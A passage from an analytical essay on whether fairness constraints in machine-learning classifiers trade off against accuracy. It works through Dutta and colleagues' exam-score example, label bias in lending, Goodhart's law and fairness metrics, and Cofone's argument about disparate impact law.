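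So the reply also defends the theorem, whose conclusion is not hidden in its premise. Wick and colleagues leave the user to judge whether the premise is true, as with the assumptions of a significance test. The comparison is a little generous, because a statistician can often check a test's assumptions against the data, whereas the bank's records fit both worlds equally well. The argument would be circular only if someone took the theorem, or a simulation that has equality built in, as evidence that real groups are equal.

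### Ideal distributions

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) seem to offer a way around the problem in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They prove that when equal opportunity lowers accuracy on the given data, there are always ideal distributions on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate.

In their setting, the labels are correct, but the features separate qualified from unqualified people less well in one group. In their example, half of each group is qualified, and exam scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other.

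| | Cut-off | Qualified people refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group, best cut-off | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Other group, best cut-off | 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Other group, equal opportunity | 2 | 2.3% | 9.1% |

The paper gives the second cut-off as 1.5, but its other figures are consistent with 2.5. If we change nothing for the privileged group, imposing equal opportunity raises the other group's error from 6.7% to 9.1%.

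Now imagine that unqualified people in the second group also averaged 0. A cut-off of 2 would then be the best one, with an error of 2.3%. The general proof makes the same move. From the observed distributions of unqualified and qualified people, P₀ and P₁, it forms a new one proportional to

P₀^(1−w) · P₁^w

and adjusts w until the fair cut-off becomes the best. In the example, w = −1/3 moves the unqualified average from 1 to 0.

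The existence of such a distribution shows very little about the real one, because the proof begins with a classifier and builds a distribution to suit it. The same construction works for a classifier that nobody would call fair. Suppose we want a cut-off of 3 for the second group, which would turn away 16% of its qualified members. We can leave the unqualified average at 1 and move the qualified average to 5. A cut-off of 3 is now the best one, with an error of 2.3%, and it satisfies equal opportunity on these imagined scores. Dutta and colleagues would exclude this classifier because they also require fairness on the actual scores, but that requirement is the constraint that needed justifying.

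They acknowledge that the ideal distributions are not unique, and suggest picking the pair closest to the given data. That is a reasonable convention, but the real bias may be large. They also acknowledge that one interpretation of their result implicitly assumes that, in the construct space, both groups are as easy to separate as the better-measured group is in the data. This assumption resembles "we're all equal", and it also needs outside evidence.

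An employer who cares only about accuracy has a further problem in the exam example, because the next candidate sits the same uninformative exam. A cut-off of 2 misjudges 9.1% of the second group, however well it would do in an ideal world. The bank in World 1 avoids this problem because only its labels are wrong. New applicants' files are sound, so a better rule makes more accurate decisions about the next applicant.

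As a practical remedy, Dutta and colleagues propose collecting more information. In their example, a second test on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2 would lower the group's best possible error from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error under equal opportunity from 9.1% to 7.3%. Cooper and Abrams object to remedies of this kind because they burden groups that already face more surveillance with even more of it. Dutta and colleagues answer that applicants for jobs or loans often want the chance to provide more information about themselves, and that an institution can collect it from everyone.

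### What kind of reason accuracy gives

Suppose the bank has good evidence that it is in World 1. The great strength of the argument from accuracy is then that it works even on a lender who rejects every moral premise. It also agrees with the widely held moral view that people shouldn't bear the consequences of other people's faulty measurements, a principle Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) endorse in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* When the bank refuses someone who would have repaid because of an officer's mistake, it wrongs the applicant and loses a good customer, and either is a reason to stop.

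Accuracy justifies the constraint only temporarily, though. From the same audit that shows it is in World 1, the bank can estimate the mislabelling rate and correct the records. ERM then finds the right rule without the constraint. So the constraint is most useful to a lender whose evidence is good enough to detect serious bias but too rough to correct it. If the bank later buys data that predict repayment better in group A than in group B, the most accurate rule may well approve a larger share of group A's repayers. A lender who adopted equal opportunity for accuracy's sake would then drop it, while one who thinks all repayers deserve the same chance would keep it.

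A lender that cares only about accuracy also chooses its fairness criterion by how its data were corrupted. In Blum and Stangl's model, demographic parity and equal opportunity both recover the best rule if officers mislabel repayers, but demographic parity on the surviving records fails to do so if they lose the repayers' files instead. As moral claims, Weerts and colleagues read demographic parity to mean that the groups deserve the decision equally, whatever their members' true labels, and equalized odds to mean that people with the same true label deserve it equally. What applicants deserve doesn't depend on whether officers mislabel repayers or lose their files, so the type of corruption is an odd basis for choosing a criterion.

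Accuracy also does not explain why some groups matter more than others. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in an online textbook, considers an employer who rejects left-handed applicants. We might find this arbitrary and irrational, but handedness would be of special concern only if it limited people's opportunities across the board and shaped their standing in society. If the bank's officers had mislabelled left-handed repayers, the recovery theorem would apply unchanged, and a lender who cared only about accuracy would have just as much reason to act as if the bias were racial.

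The largest gap in the argument from accuracy concerns past injustice. Weerts and colleagues distinguish measurement bias from what an earlier framework calls life's bias. If clerks are more lenient about late payments from men, measurement bias makes women look like worse borrowers than they are. Life's bias can make women more likely to miss payments, for example because they are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. Weerts and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from the data alone which of the two is at work.

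World 2 therefore covers morally different cases. Group B might repay less often because of its members' free choices, or because decades of discrimination left them without savings. The constraint adds ten errors in both cases, so a lender concerned only with accuracy has no reason to distinguish them. Many people would say that in the second case the lender, or society, owes group B something. They may be right, but their conclusion requires a premise about justice. They also need to consider what would help group B. Weerts and colleagues note that a loan harms a borrower who then defaults, so equal approval rates can hurt the people they are supposed to compensate.

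### Objections to the terms of the debate

Cooper and Abrams would probably think even this division of labour gives accuracy too large a role. They argue that if past discrimination has corrupted the labels, then agreement with the labels partly measures unfairness, and a trade-off between fairness and accuracy becomes a trade-off between fairness and unfairness, which they call "tautological". They also object to equating fairness with equal rates. Their example is affirmative action, which departs from strictly equal treatment to repair an earlier inequality, while a parity metric computed on today's decisions does not account for that history.

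The first objection is right about World 1 but fails in World 2, where the labels are sound and the ten extra errors are real misjudgments by the bank. Cooper and Abrams can reply that label bias is common enough to have motivated the whole field. That seems fair, but it only gives us a reason to investigate the labels in each case. They go too far when they write that, to their knowledge, nobody in algorithmic fairness had tried to model existing unfairness explicitly. Jiang and Nachum had done so two years earlier, by assuming that an unbiased label function underlies the biased one, and so had Blum and Stangl.

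Their most useful proposal is that researchers should vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds. The bank can do this, and its conclusion holds for any mislabelling rate above 20%, so it would stand even with considerable doubt about the officers. A bank with a threshold of 45% and a best guess of 50% should be much more hesitant.

### When a metric becomes a target

Weerts and colleagues take their title from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that fairness metrics are especially prone to this. A metric is a simple stand-in for a complicated idea, and an algorithm will satisfy it in whatever way least reduces the algorithm's performance.

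One of their examples is a test for a deadly disease whose treatment has severe side effects. The disease is equally common in both groups, but one group more often has no symptoms. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people in each group are ill, and the test finds all 100 in one group but only the 50 with symptoms in the other. Demographic parity requires the doctors to treat 50 more people in the second group, with no way to tell who is ill. About three of those 50 will be ill. The other 47, who belong to the group the constraint was meant to protect, will suffer the side effects without any benefit.

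By contrast, Weerts and colleagues agree that if biased managers lower every appraisal score in a group by roughly the same amount, a proportionately lower cut-off for that group undoes the bias. The groups are equal in both examples, but the measurement still ranks people within the group only in the second. The recovery theorem also depends on this ranking.

A defender of the accuracy argument has a decent reply to Goodhart's law. The lender uses the constraint to find an accurate classifier and will judge the result by true error, so the metric need not remain a good measure of fairness. The best classifier does have to satisfy the constraint and fit the records better than the other fair classifiers. The reply is weaker when nobody can measure true error, because the metric is then the only visible sign of success. One example is the networks that memorised their training labels and so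 met an error-rate constraint without treating the groups alike on new data.

### The argument in discrimination law

Cofone is concerned with the legal consequences of a supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. American law on disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on a protected group. By Cofone's account, an employer or lender can defend such a practice as a business necessity, and courts and agencies have said that a less discriminatory alternative has to be comparably effective. If fairness constraints always reduced accuracy, a company could always say that the constrained model was less effective. Cofone argues that this general trade-off is a myth. A model predicts only a proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know, such as rearrest for reoffending, so a drop in measured accuracy may not be a real loss.

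Cofone accepts that the trade-off is real when the fairness criterion doesn't refer to accuracy, the predicted variable closely tracks the real objective, and that variable is unbiased. The example is a skin cancer model trained on biopsy results, where requiring equal rates of positive diagnosis across groups would produce missed cancers or needless biopsies.

The first condition is a mistake. Equal opportunity and equalized odds can conflict with accuracy, though Cofone reasons that they cannot because they already involve it. They require two groups to have equal error rates of some kind, but they don't require the errors to be few. In Dutta and colleagues' exam example, which a company could cite in court, equal opportunity raises one group's error from 6.7% to 9.1% even though all the labels are right.

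The central claim holds without this condition. There is no general trade-off, and a company that objects that a constraint would reduce accuracy should have to show that its target is sound. However, Cofone also infers that because constraints often don't reduce accuracy, companies have no business justification for refusing them. That doesn't follow for any particular company, which may be in World 2. A regulator who says that a constraint won't reduce accuracy needs evidence about the labels as much as the company does.

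Cofone has another argument that avoids this problem. Research on model multiplicity has found that many models almost always have about the same accuracy on the recorded labels, and that they can differ considerably in how they treat groups. A company that picks the least discriminatory of these loses almost no accuracy, even measured against its own labels. This argument doesn't assume that the records are biased, but it shows only that a company can be fairer with little loss of accuracy, whereas Blum and Stangl argue for a gain. If a company says that every fairer model is less accurate, the question is again whether its labels are correct. For the bank in the example, an audit of a few dozen files would largely settle that.
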